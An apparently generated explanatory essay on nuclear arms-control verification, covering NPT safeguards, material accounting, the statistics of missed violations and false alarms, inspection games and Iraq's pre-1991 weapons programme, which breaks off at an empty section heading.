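# Verifying hidden intentions: what missed and imagined weapons programmes teach about screening value systems

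## What can inspectors verify, and why are intentions not on the list?

Arms-control verification aims to find out whether a state is keeping a promise not to make certain weapons. Two mistakes about Iraq shaped its modern history. The first was a missed violation, in which a party is judged to be complying when it is not. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a massive secret weapons programme, part of it near the activities under inspection, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's report to the US Congress, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The second was a false accusation, in which a complying party is judged to be in violation. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that no longer existed.

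Anyone who must admit or exclude others based on their aims risks both errors. Suppose a body had to divide humanity's long-term resources among rival value systems, meaning sets of ultimate aims in whose name a person, group or other agent claims a share. Some claimants might hide abhorrent aims to be admitted. Nobody has run such a body, but people have been inspecting nuclear sites for more than sixty years, and the limits of what they can find out are fairly well understood.

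### The treaty and its bargain

That promise is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, amounts to a trade. The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) undertake not to pass weapons on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons. In exchange, all members keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and have a claim on one another's equipment and know-how.

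Non-nuclear members also accept safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The IAEA predates the treaty, having grown out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme in 1957. Its founding statute requires it both to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to make sure that its help is not used for military ends. These aims are in tension because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

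### From declaration to conclusion

Each non-nuclear member signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a template called *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Its stated objective is to detect, in good time, the diversion of significant quantities of that material to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". A significant quantity is, roughly, enough that nobody can rule out a bomb. Because the objective includes unknown purposes, inspectors who find that a bomb's worth of plutonium has left the peaceful programme do not have to show what anyone wanted it for.

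The process starts with the state's own declaration. The state sets up a national system for tracking nuclear material and sends the IAEA an initial report of all the material it holds, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility, then reports changes in stock as they happen, and the agency keeps a running inventory.

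Accounting comes next. Inspectors and operators divide facilities into "material balance areas", zones drawn so that someone can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. Suppose a fuel factory opens the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 500 and ships 450. The books say that 1,050 kilograms should be there. If the year-end count finds 1,048, the remainder is "material unaccounted for":

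opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 1,000 + 500 − 450 − 1,048 = 2 kilograms

Somebody may have taken those two kilograms, or they may be sitting in a pipe. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that all the material may also have been present and measured, with instruments that were slightly off. At a big enough plant, ordinary measurement error can produce an alarming discrepancy. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, put the usual discrepancy at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, at half to one per cent of the plutonium passing through. At that rate, even a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year would have an annual discrepancy of half to one significant quantity.

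Inspectors visit to check the accounts by comparing reports with records, making their own measurements, testing the calibration of the plant's instruments and taking samples. INFCIRC/153 tightly limits these inspections. On routine visits inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" agreed beforehand, and they normally give between a day's and a week's notice, depending on how sensitive the material is, though they can make some visits unannounced. If the state's information looks inadequate, they can seek a special inspection elsewhere, but they must first consult the state and then either get its agreement or take the dispute to the agency's Board of Governors, on which member states sit.

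Seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is, between inspectors' visits. Inspectors don't have to remeasure a container they have already measured if its tamper-indicating seal is intact. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's own totals for 2025 as nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

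The technical conclusion of this effort is rather modest. INFCIRC/153 defines it as the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period, with its limits of accuracy. From these figures and its other information, the IAEA draws a yearly conclusion about each state. The Board may then act if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place, even if it does not find that one did. It must weigh how much assurance the inspections have given and offer the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but a state that refuses to open its records can still be reported to the UN Security Council without proof that any material is missing.

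### Correct, complete, and still ambiguous

By weighing and counting, inspectors can show, within a margin of error, that a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the listed place and amount. A declaration is complete if it leaves out nothing that should be on it. Better scales at the listed sites do little to verify completeness, because an undeclared plant would be somewhere else.

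Iraq had exploited this gap, and in the 1990s the IAEA set out to verify completeness as well. Its main new instrument was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and broader access.

Sources disagree about whether the agency had the right to check completeness under the older agreements. The IAEA (2022) holds in its *Safeguards Glossary* that those agreements always covered more than the material a state declares. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran*, a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, describes how much resistance this reading met at the Board in 1995. Brazil's governor called it a new concept with no legal basis, and argued that proving the absence of undeclared activities would require actions that the drafters of INFCIRC/153 had never considered. The wording favours the agency on scope, since "all" material is hard to read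 as "all declared material". Brazil had the stronger argument about means, because an inspector confined to agreed strategic points is poorly placed to look for an undeclared plant.

The agency reports on the two properties separately in its yearly conclusions. The IAEA reported that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force during 2024. For 75 of them, it concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the *declared* material. The agency had not finished looking for undeclared material in those 61 states, and it was not accusing them of having any.

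The Office of Technology Assessment observed that inspectors can sometimes demonstrate a violation beyond doubt, but that nobody can definitively establish compliance. The IAEA offers "credible assurances" and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

Even a correct and complete declaration may leave open the purpose of what it lists. Uranium enrichment is the standard example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. A centrifuge plant raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas through linked groups of machines called cascades, in which each stage passes on slightly richer gas than it received. If the operator feeds the product through again, it becomes richer still.

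Cochran relays a list by the physicist Marvin Miller of the ways in which a state could turn this technology to weapons:

- It could secretly make weapons-grade uranium in a plant under safeguards. This has been risky since the mid-1990s, when inspectors began collecting stray particles from surfaces near the cascades and analysing them.
- It could build a hidden plant. One able to produce 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year would take up about 500 square metres, little more than a basketball court, and probably draw less than 100 kilowatts.
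- It could take over its own declared plant and rearrange the cascades. A centrifuge plant typically settles into full production within hours of such a change.

Safeguards work least well against a takeover, in which a state turns a civil plant to weapons use. Until then the plant is legal, and inspectors may have reported no violations there. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that safeguards cannot keep a state from stockpiling bomb material inside a civil programme and then withdrawing.

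### Three things called intention

At this point, people usually say that what matters is what the state intends. "Intends" can mean at least three different things, which leave very different evidence.

If a government has decided to build a weapon and has people working on it, the work tends to leave physical traces, because parts of it have little civilian use. The IAEA Director General's 2006 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, contains several possible examples. Iran had shown inspectors a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape suited to the core of a bomb. The agency was also asking about alleged studies of high-explosives testing and of a missile re-entry vehicle. Even this evidence did not show that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Iran maintained that foreign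 middlemen had supplied the document unasked, and the agency had no indication that anyone had used it.

A government may instead acquire the means to build a weapon and put off deciding whether to build one. This leaves many traces, but nearly all of them could have an innocent explanation. The same report describes efforts by an Iranian research centre with defence ties to buy magnets, balancing machines, mass spectrometers and fluorine-handling equipment, all potentially useful for enrichment. A former head of the centre, who was also a university professor, said he had used his connections at the centre to buy equipment for his university. Sampling might show whether a given machine had ever touched uranium, but not what the buyers had hoped to be able to do in ten years' time. The treaty forbids making or acquiring nuclear weapons and seeking help to make them, but it does not forbid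 wanting to be able to make them, so proof of that wish alone would not establish a violation.

Finally, a government may plan to obey the rules for now and break them later, and this intention may leave no physical trace. A state that means to comply until it has enough enriched uranium, and then leave the treaty, has every reason to behave as a sincere state does, and perhaps to file its reports more punctually. The best evidence an outsider can hope to find is a memorandum, an overheard conversation, or a stockpile larger than the country's reactors could use, though the stockpile again has innocent explanations. Plans also change. If a sincere government falls, its successor inherits the centrifuges and may have different plans for them.

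By the time of its 2006 report, the IAEA had spent more than three years trying to reconstruct two decades of undeclared Iranian nuclear work. On correctness, the report's closing assessment found that all the material Iran had declared was accounted for. The IAEA could not confirm completeness, because gaps in its knowledge, including the role of the military, kept it from giving assurance that nothing undeclared remained. It wrote that its conclusions rest on verifiable information and are "of necessity, limited to past and present nuclear activities", and so it could not "make a judgement about, or reach a conclusion on, future compliance or intentions". It added that this holds for every state.

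Inspectors can say a good deal about a decision that people are already carrying out, because it is a present activity, and they can do so without using the word "intention". In a speech later published as the IAEA's *Challenges in Nuclear Verification*, Yukiya Amano, then its Director General, recalled telling the Board in 2011 that credible information pointed to Iranian work "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device". It is hard to describe work that way without implying something about its purpose, but Amano insisted that the agency had drawn no conclusion and was saying only that Iran had "a case to answer". Inspectors still cannot verify a wish that nobody has acted on or a plan for a later date.

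### Who judges what

Somebody has to judge those things, or at least act as if they had, and in practice the task falls to three different parties.

Inspectors establish and report facts about material and activities, with the consent of the state they inspect. The IAEA informs the Board, which makes the decisions. Amano described the agency as neither a political actor nor a nuclear police force.

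Intelligence agencies work without a state's consent, using informants, intercepted messages and satellites, and governments do ask them what a foreign leader wants. They might obtain a memorandum that an inspector's seals and swabs would not reveal. But their findings are much less solid than an inspector's, because their sources are often secret and an accused state cannot easily answer evidence it has not seen. Inspectors and agencies need each other. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the IAEA's chance of finding hidden plants would depend heavily on intelligence from its member states. It also noted that inspectors had taken samples at North Korean facilities that the United States almost certainly could never have visited.

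Governments decide what to do, whether on the Board, in the Security Council or alone. They can impose sanctions or go to war, but they can also try to make a state's intentions matter less. In 2006 the Board wanted Iran to suspend all enrichment and reconsider building a heavy-water reactor. It called these steps confidence-building measures, which the IAEA carefully distinguished from safeguards obligations. Stopping centrifuges does not reveal a state's plans, but it means the state would need longer to produce uranium for a weapon.

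Inspectors, analysts and governments can all miss a violation or make a false accusation. Inspectors miss a violation when they vouch for a declaration while a hidden plant is running, and analysts make a false accusation when they read ordinary purchases as weapons work. How often either happens depends partly on how sensitive designers make the test. Governments can inherit these errors or add their own, often after a report that gives no verdict. In June 2026, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service, noted "with grave concern" that the IAEA had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. Inspectors can stop at that finding, but governments still have to decide whether to act or wait.

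## How does a verification test trade missed violations against false alarms?

Before raising an alarm over two kilograms of uranium unaccounted for at a factory, an inspector needs to know how much missing uranium would matter and how large a discrepancy the plant's measurement errors alone could produce.

The IAEA calls the amount of material that matters a significant quantity. It sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Each figure allows for losses in manufacture. Cochran argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that highly skilled designers could get a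 one-kiloton explosion from one kilogram of plutonium, and that builders with little technical skill would need only three.

Speed also matters, because an alarm is of little use once the bomb exists. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium still inside irradiated fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve. Cochran quoted the agency's timeliness goals from an earlier edition of its glossary. The agency aimed to detect a diversion within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium outside irradiated fuel, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. He found the one-month goal puzzling, since a state that started with metal could finish its bomb parts in a third of that time. He also thought a month was too short for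 diplomats to stop a state that had already begun.

### Where the alarm goes

For a plant that handles powders or solutions, the IAEA estimates the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce in the figure for material unaccounted for. If no material has been diverted, about two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of zero.

Inspectors then choose a false-alarm probability, the chance that the test raises an alarm when there is no violation. If they choose 5 per cent, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the alarm has to sit 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The Office of Technology Assessment worked this out for a plant with a measurement error of 2 kilograms:

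alarm level = 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 kilograms

If someone removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the results scatter around 8 instead of zero. The test misses the theft only if the measurement is at least 4.7 kilograms too low, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. The detection probability, the chance that the test raises an alarm when there is a violation, is therefore about 99 per cent.

With an error of 8 kilograms, the same rule puts the alarm at 13.2 kilograms, which is 5.2 kilograms more than the amount stolen. Inspectors now catch the theft only if the measurement is too high by at least that much, which has about a 26 per cent chance of happening.

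In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment gave the IAEA's goals as 90 per cent detection of a significant quantity with 5 per cent false alarms. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, so meeting these goals requires a measurement error of no more than about 2.7 kilograms. Errors at large reprocessing plants are much larger. Until the mid-1980s the IAEA's accounting goal for such plants assumed an error of 1 per cent of the plutonium passing through. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium, so a 1 per cent error would be 80 kilograms. An annual balance would then detect an 8-kilogram theft about 6 per cent of the time, barely above the 5 per cent false alarm rate.

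The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that conventional accounting could not give high confidence at plants processing much over 100 tonnes a year. As an alternative, it pointed to daily or weekly measurements inside the plant, which the IAEA had not yet shown to work at that scale. Cameras and seals also help, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

### Moving the alarm or improving the test

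Inspectors with a poor instrument can always catch more thefts by lowering the alarm level, but they pay in false alarms. The same formula gives these results for a loss of 8 kilograms:

| Measurement error | Alarm level | False-alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 18.6 kg | 1% | 9% |
| 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 5% | 26% |
| 8 kg | 6.6 kg | 21% | 57% |
| 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 1% | 95% |
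| 2 kg | 3.3 kg | 5% | 99% |

While the error stays at 8 kilograms, inspectors can reduce false alarms only by missing more violations, and vice versa. Cutting the error to 2 kilograms lets them reduce both.

Some safeguards specialists have nonetheless proposed lowering the alarm threshold at plants that are hard to measure, and accepting false alarms 20 or even 30 per cent of the time. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a plant with a threshold of 8 kilograms, where inspectors would detect an 8-kilogram loss half the time. Halving the threshold would raise detection of that loss to 79 per cent and false alarms from 5 to 21 per cent. Each alarm would only start a search for an explanation, but inspectors who investigate so many false alarms may stop taking them seriously, and the lower threshold could then catch less than the old one did. The IAEA has instead favoured fewer false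 alarms, and its current glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability.

Better tests take more money and time, but neither removes every kind of error. Averaging repeated measurements divides the random error by the square root of the number of repeats, so sixteen independent weighings would reduce a random error of 8 kilograms to 2. Repetition does not reduce a consistent error, such as that of a scale that always reads 1 per cent low.

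Where the material sits in separate containers, inspectors can also open more of them. The IAEA uses a formula for the number to check:

sample = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the inspectors' maximum acceptable chance of missing a theft, and D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief who wants 8 kilograms must empty four. Inspectors must then open 44 cans for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one empty, but only 16 for a 50 per cent chance. Checking more cans adds almost no false alarms, because an empty can is hard to mistake for a full one.

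### From an alarm to a probability

After an alarm, a government wants to know how likely it is that the monitored state is cheating. That depends on the test's detection and false-alarm probabilities and on the prior, which is the probability given to a violation before considering the evidence.

Imagine 2,000 inspections and a prior of 5 per cent, so that 100 of the inspected states are in violation and 1,900 are complying. With 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, inspectors would get 90 alarms from violators and 95 from states that had done nothing wrong:

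probability of violation after an alarm = 90 ÷ (90 + 95) = 49 per cent

Anyone who accused a state because of such an alarm would be wrong slightly more often than right, even though the test misses only one violator in ten. A clean result is more informative. Ten violators and 1,805 complying states would pass, so the probability that a state with a clean result is a violator is 10 ÷ 1,815, or about 0.6 per cent.

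Both figures are applications of Bayes' rule, which for an alarm is:

(prior × detection) ÷ (prior × detection + (1 − prior) × false alarm)

A second alarm from an independent test would raise the 49 per cent to about 94 per cent. A second alarm from the same faulty scale or the same informant as the first would leave it at 49 per cent.

This arithmetic holds only if the inspectors could have found the violation. If a state does its weapons work where they never look, as Iraq did at undeclared sites before 1991, the declared sites will give a clean result 95 per cent of the time whether the state is cheating or not. The probability of cheating then stays at 5 per cent after either a clean result or an alarm.

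Most cases lie between full coverage and none. Suppose a violator is as likely to use a hidden site as a declared one. One clean result at the declared sites then lowers the probability of violation from 5 per cent to only about 2.8 per cent. Even a hundred clean results would not bring it below about 2.6 per cent, because tests at declared sites cannot detect a violation at a hidden one.

### When to act

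A probability is still not a decision. Let *p* be the probability of violation once the evidence is in, *M* the cost of a missed violation and *F* the cost of a false accusation. A judge who does nothing risks an expected cost of *p* × *M*. One who acts against the party risks (1 − *p*) × *F*. Acting is the better bet when the first product is larger, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

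The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of violation above which the judge acts against the party. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, and an alarm that raises the probability to 49 per cent is not quite enough to act on. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, and the same alarm is easily enough. Two governments that agree on all the evidence can therefore still reach opposite decisions if they weigh the two errors differently.

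If a miss is considered more than 19 times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold drops below the 5 per cent prior. The judge would then act before any inspection, and only a clean result could prevent it. Above about 180 times, even a clean result would not prevent action, so no inspection report could change the decision. A government that describes a missed weapon as an unlimited catastrophe has put itself in this position, perhaps without noticing.

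The harm from a mistake also depends on what "acting" means. A second look at a storage tank does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a small probability of a violation justifies it. A wrongful invasion does great harm, so the threshold for invading should be far higher. The formula also includes only the harm from mistakes. If acting does great harm even against a real violator, or may fail to stop the programme, the threshold rises further.

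A false alarm becomes a false accusation only when someone acts on it as proof. Inspectors are not supposed to do this, and the Office of Technology Assessment stressed that they never assume a theft just because a result exceeds the alarm level.

### When the inspected party adapts

States can study a test and adapt to it, but the discussion so far has treated violations much like manufacturing faults, whose frequency doesn't depend on how anyone tests for them. A state that knows inspectors are looking for empty cans could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 cans in the store. Every can would be short by 4 per cent, and inspectors would need an accurate instrument to notice. An operator could also add and remove material at random while inspectors calibrate their system, which would make the measurement error look larger, and later hide a theft within that error.

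Inspection games are mathematical models of this contest. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish them from quality control because the inspector faces an adversary who acts strategically. The subject began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, asked how to sample items when the inspected party might have tampered with them to make detection less likely.

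A two-by-two game set out by Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows how false alarms complicate deterrence. The inspector either verifies or stays away, and the state either complies or violates. Suppose that an undetected violation is worth 10 to the state and a detected one costs it 10. A missed violation costs the inspector 20 and a detected one 2, since the inspector would rather there had been none. A false alarm costs each side 1. With 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, the average payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's first:

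| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector verifies | −0.05, −0.05 | −3.8, −8 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −20, +10 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the state were certain to comply, the inspector could avoid false alarms by staying away. The state would then gain by violating, which would bring the inspector back, and the state would return to compliance. The game settles only when each side makes the other indifferent. If the inspector verifies with probability *v*, the state is indifferent when

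−0.05*v* = −8*v* + 10(1 − *v*)

which gives a *v* of about 56 per cent. The same calculation for the inspector has the state violating about 0.3 per cent of the time. In Bayes' rule the prior was an input. Here it comes out of the game, and it would change if the test did.

The quality of the test decides whether deterrence is possible at all. Leaving false alarms aside, a state that is sure to face verification complies only if

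detection probability > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 90 per cent chance of detection therefore deters any state that would gain less than nine times the penalty from a successful violation. A 26 per cent chance deters only states that would gain less than about a third of the penalty. In the game above, the gain equals the penalty, so a state facing the 26 per cent test would violate even if the inspector verified every time.

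The inspector can do better by committing in advance, which the mathematician Michael Maschler called "inspector leadership" in the 1960s. In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always verifies and publicly commits to the lowest false-alarm probability that still deters the state, which then complies. If the state's gain from an undetected theft equals its penalty for a detected one, and we ignore the small harm false alarms do to the state, inspectors need a 50 per cent chance of detection. To guard against an 8-kilogram theft, they would therefore set the alarm at 8 kilograms. An instrument with a 2-kilogram error would then produce about three false alarms in 100,000 tests, while one with an 8-kilogram error would produce them in about 16 per cent of tests. A poor instrument can still deter theft, but honest states bear much of the burden through false alarms.

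Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the idea to a series of inspections and observed that various international safeguards systems announce their procedures beforehand. They suggest that if the timing of detection doesn't matter to either side, the inspector need not raise an alarm until the last stage, when the most information is available. This approach is poorly suited to a bomb programme that might need only ten days.

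Dresher's best-known game is about when to inspect. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution, and its smallest case has two periods and a single inspection. Let a successful violation be worth 1 to the state and a detected one cost it 1, with detection certain if the two coincide. An inspector who always waited for the second period would invite a violation in the first. One who always went early would leave the second unguarded. The best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third and otherwise in the second. If the state violates at once, it expects

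(2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 1) = 1/3

If the state waits, there is a one-third chance that the inspector will use up the inspection and leave it free to violate, so waiting is also worth 1/3. Without a commitment, both sides randomise, and the state violates five times in nine. If the inspector commits to the plan, the state complies while the inspection is unused and violates only in the one case in three where it has been used. Inspectors should therefore not reveal that they have run out of visits.

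Officials and political scientists have often complained that such models assume a state may cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies, convincingly, that nobody can show compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### Disputed priors and costs

The numbers in these calculations are less reliable than the algebra. Even the measurement error is an estimate, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the data behind it at reprocessing plants were often incomplete or poor, so inspectors rarely had firm grounds to challenge an operator's figures. Detection probabilities for hidden plants are even less reliable, because nobody knows how many plants were never found.

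The prior probability of a violation is even harder to estimate. An analyst doesn't have 2,000 similar states to count and has to argue from a government's history, its enemies and its past lies. The alarm in the earlier example raises the probability of a violation to about 15 per cent if the prior is 1 per cent instead of 5, and to about 89 per cent if the prior is 30 per cent. The IAEA does not judge intentions, so it takes no position on the prior, even when it maps the technical routes by which a state could obtain bomb material. Governments have to estimate the prior themselves, and they seldom write it down.

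They also disagree about how much harm each error does. There is no common unit for comparing a missed weapon with a wrongful war, and the people who would suffer most from a false accusation are usually citizens of the accused state, who have no say in where the accuser sets the threshold. In a foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the game theorist Akira Okada notes that an inspector who assumes a violation will happen, and wants only to find it quickly, can plan with technical figures such as detection probabilities, but that deterrence also requires "political parameters", including how much the other side wants what it has promised not to take. To know whether a 90 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a government, an inspector would have to know how much that government values a bomb, which is itself a question about its aims.

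## How did inspectors and intelligence agencies miss Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991?

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a 40-megawatt research reactor that Iraq had bought from France and was about to start up. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and the reactor would have been under safeguards, but Israel was convinced that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons.

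Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraqi scientists put the reactor's maximum output at 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high, and Israeli ones about four times as high. The reactor would therefore have needed about four years to produce a significant quantity by the Iraqi estimate, but only about one year by the Israeli estimate.

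Historians still argue over what the strike achieved. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that it set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a slower technical route. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran Iraq's enrichment work, told inspectors much the same, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Israel. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) describes an Iraqi engineer who visited CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1979 and asked detailed questions about a very large magnet. Gsponer, who worked there, concluded that Iraq wanted such magnets to enrich uranium. So Iraq was looking into enrichment before the strike, but it did not formally commit to it until late 1981. It also decided to keep any work outside safeguards strictly secret.

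### A method from the 1940s

Iraq's first choice was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used, in machines called calutrons, to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of ions (electrically charged atoms) and fires it into a vacuum chamber between the poles of a magnet, which bends the beam into a circle. For ions with the same charge and energy, the radius of the circle is proportional to the square root of the mass, so uranium-235 turns slightly more tightly than the heavier uranium-238.

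Iraq's main production machine had a beam radius of 1,200 millimetres. At that size, the lighter ions' circle is smaller by

1,200 × (1 − √(235/238)) = 7.6 millimetres

After half a turn the two beams are about 15 millimetres apart, and the operator can catch them in separate pockets.

The method separates uranium well but yields very little of it. Albright calculated that one machine running as designed would have collected about 2,000 grams of uranium a month, only 14 grams of it uranium-235. Seventy machines would have collected nearly 12 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, enough for about 13 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium after a second pass through smaller machines. Operators also have to stop the machines repeatedly to change parts and recover the uranium.

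The United States gave up electromagnetic isotope separation once it had a cheaper way to enrich uranium, gaseous diffusion, and specialists elsewhere came to regard electromagnetic separation as obsolete. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, objected that these specialists had ignored 46 years of progress in computers and particle accelerators, and that cost matters little to a government that badly wants a bomb.

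In a 1981 evaluation, Iraq acknowledged that electromagnetic uranium enrichment was expensive, laborious and wasteful of uranium. But the physics was in the open literature, and no international export-control list covered the main equipment. The machines had no fast-moving parts, so inexperienced engineers could build them, and a fault in one would not stop the others. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, add in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq had cheap electricity and a great deal of idle hydroelectric capacity.

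Iraq built its prototypes at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, and first separated uranium there in January 1986. The next year it hired a Yugoslav firm to build a factory at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for 70 large separators and 20 small ones. The power lines ran underground to hide how much electricity the plant used. Iraqi builders copied the plans for a twin plant at Ash Sharqat, which might survive if someone found and destroyed the first.

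By January 1991 only eight of Tarmiya's 90 separators were in place, and they worked badly. Iraq declared that Tuwaitha had produced about 640 grams of enriched uranium, averaging 7.2 per cent uranium-235, and Tarmiya about 685 grams at 4 per cent. Together these contained about 73 grams of uranium-235, roughly half a per cent of what Iraq wanted for its first bomb. Only 7.3 grams of the uranium was enriched above 20 per cent. Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the programme who later left Iraq, told Albright that the scientists had made this batch to quiet Jafar's critics.

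### Centrifuges and the crash plan

A rival team began work on centrifuges in 1987 at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad, and got much of its knowledge from Germany. In August 1988 a German centrifuge expert, Bruno Stemmler, brought secret design drawings to Baghdad, and another, Karl Heinz Schaab, later supplied carbon-fibre rotors. Iraqi trainees at a German company slipped into classified areas and copied the layout of its centrifuge piping. By mid-1990 the team was testing a machine with uranium gas. Its official goal was to have 1,000 centrifuges by 1994, making 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, but its head told Albright that 1997 or 1998 was more likely.

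Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, long before either method could supply a bomb. Later that month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the minister in charge, ordered a crash programme to build a weapon within six months from the highly enriched fuel of Iraq's research reactors. France and the Soviet Union had supplied this fuel, and the IAEA was safeguarding it. The 175 fuel elements held 39.5 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 84 per cent on average before use. They contained about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

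Engineers fitted out a laboratory at Tuwaitha to dissolve one fuel element a day and extract the uranium. They had finished test runs and cut the ends off one fresh element when the bombing of Iraq began on 17 January 1991 and wrecked the building. They never extracted any uranium. Outsiders learned about the plan only after Kamel defected in 1995.

### How close was Iraq?

The answer depends heavily on the route, and for the calutrons also on whose figures one uses:

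| Estimate | Source of uranium | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several Action Team inspectors | Safeguarded reactor fuel | A device by the end of 1991, perhaps by the middle of the year |
| Davis and Kay | Calutrons | Enough material for a bomb in 18 to 30 months |
| Albright | Calutrons, starting from low-enriched uranium | Enough for a bomb in 1992 at the earliest, probably at least a year or two later |
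| Albright | Calutrons, starting from natural uranium | Enough for a bomb in mid-1993 at the earliest, probably at least a year or two later |
| Albright | Calutrons and centrifuges together | Enough for a first bomb by 1995 and almost 20 by 2000 |

The IAEA set up the Action Team in April 1991 to inspect Iraq. Its members first estimated that Tarmiya, once finished, would make 12 to 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, though a few thought it could exceed 20. Davis and Kay estimated 15 to 30 kilograms. These figures assumed that the machines would run as designed, and Jafar had encouraged the inspectors to believe he had solved most of the problems.

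Albright later worked through the monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized. In 1990 the main separators at Tuwaitha in effect ran at their design currents only 15 per cent of the time. Inspectors had first thought the figure was 35 per cent, but that was the share of each run the machine spent collecting uranium. In the month Iraq first declared to be Tarmiya's best, the plant's separators reached about 5 per cent of their intended output. Albright thought the plant might have made only a few kilograms a year without improvements. His figures deserve more weight because they are based on how the machines performed. They also mean that inspectors overestimated the programme's main plant just after discovering the programme.

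The estimate for the crash plan is less certain, because Iraq still had to finish designing the explosive lenses that would compress the uranium and the device that would start the chain reaction. An IAEA summary published by the Acronym Institute described major progress on the weapon itself but "significant hurdles" before a first device. The design was also about 120 centimetres across, while Iraq's Al Hussein missile needed a warhead of 70 to 80 centimetres.

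### What the inspectors saw

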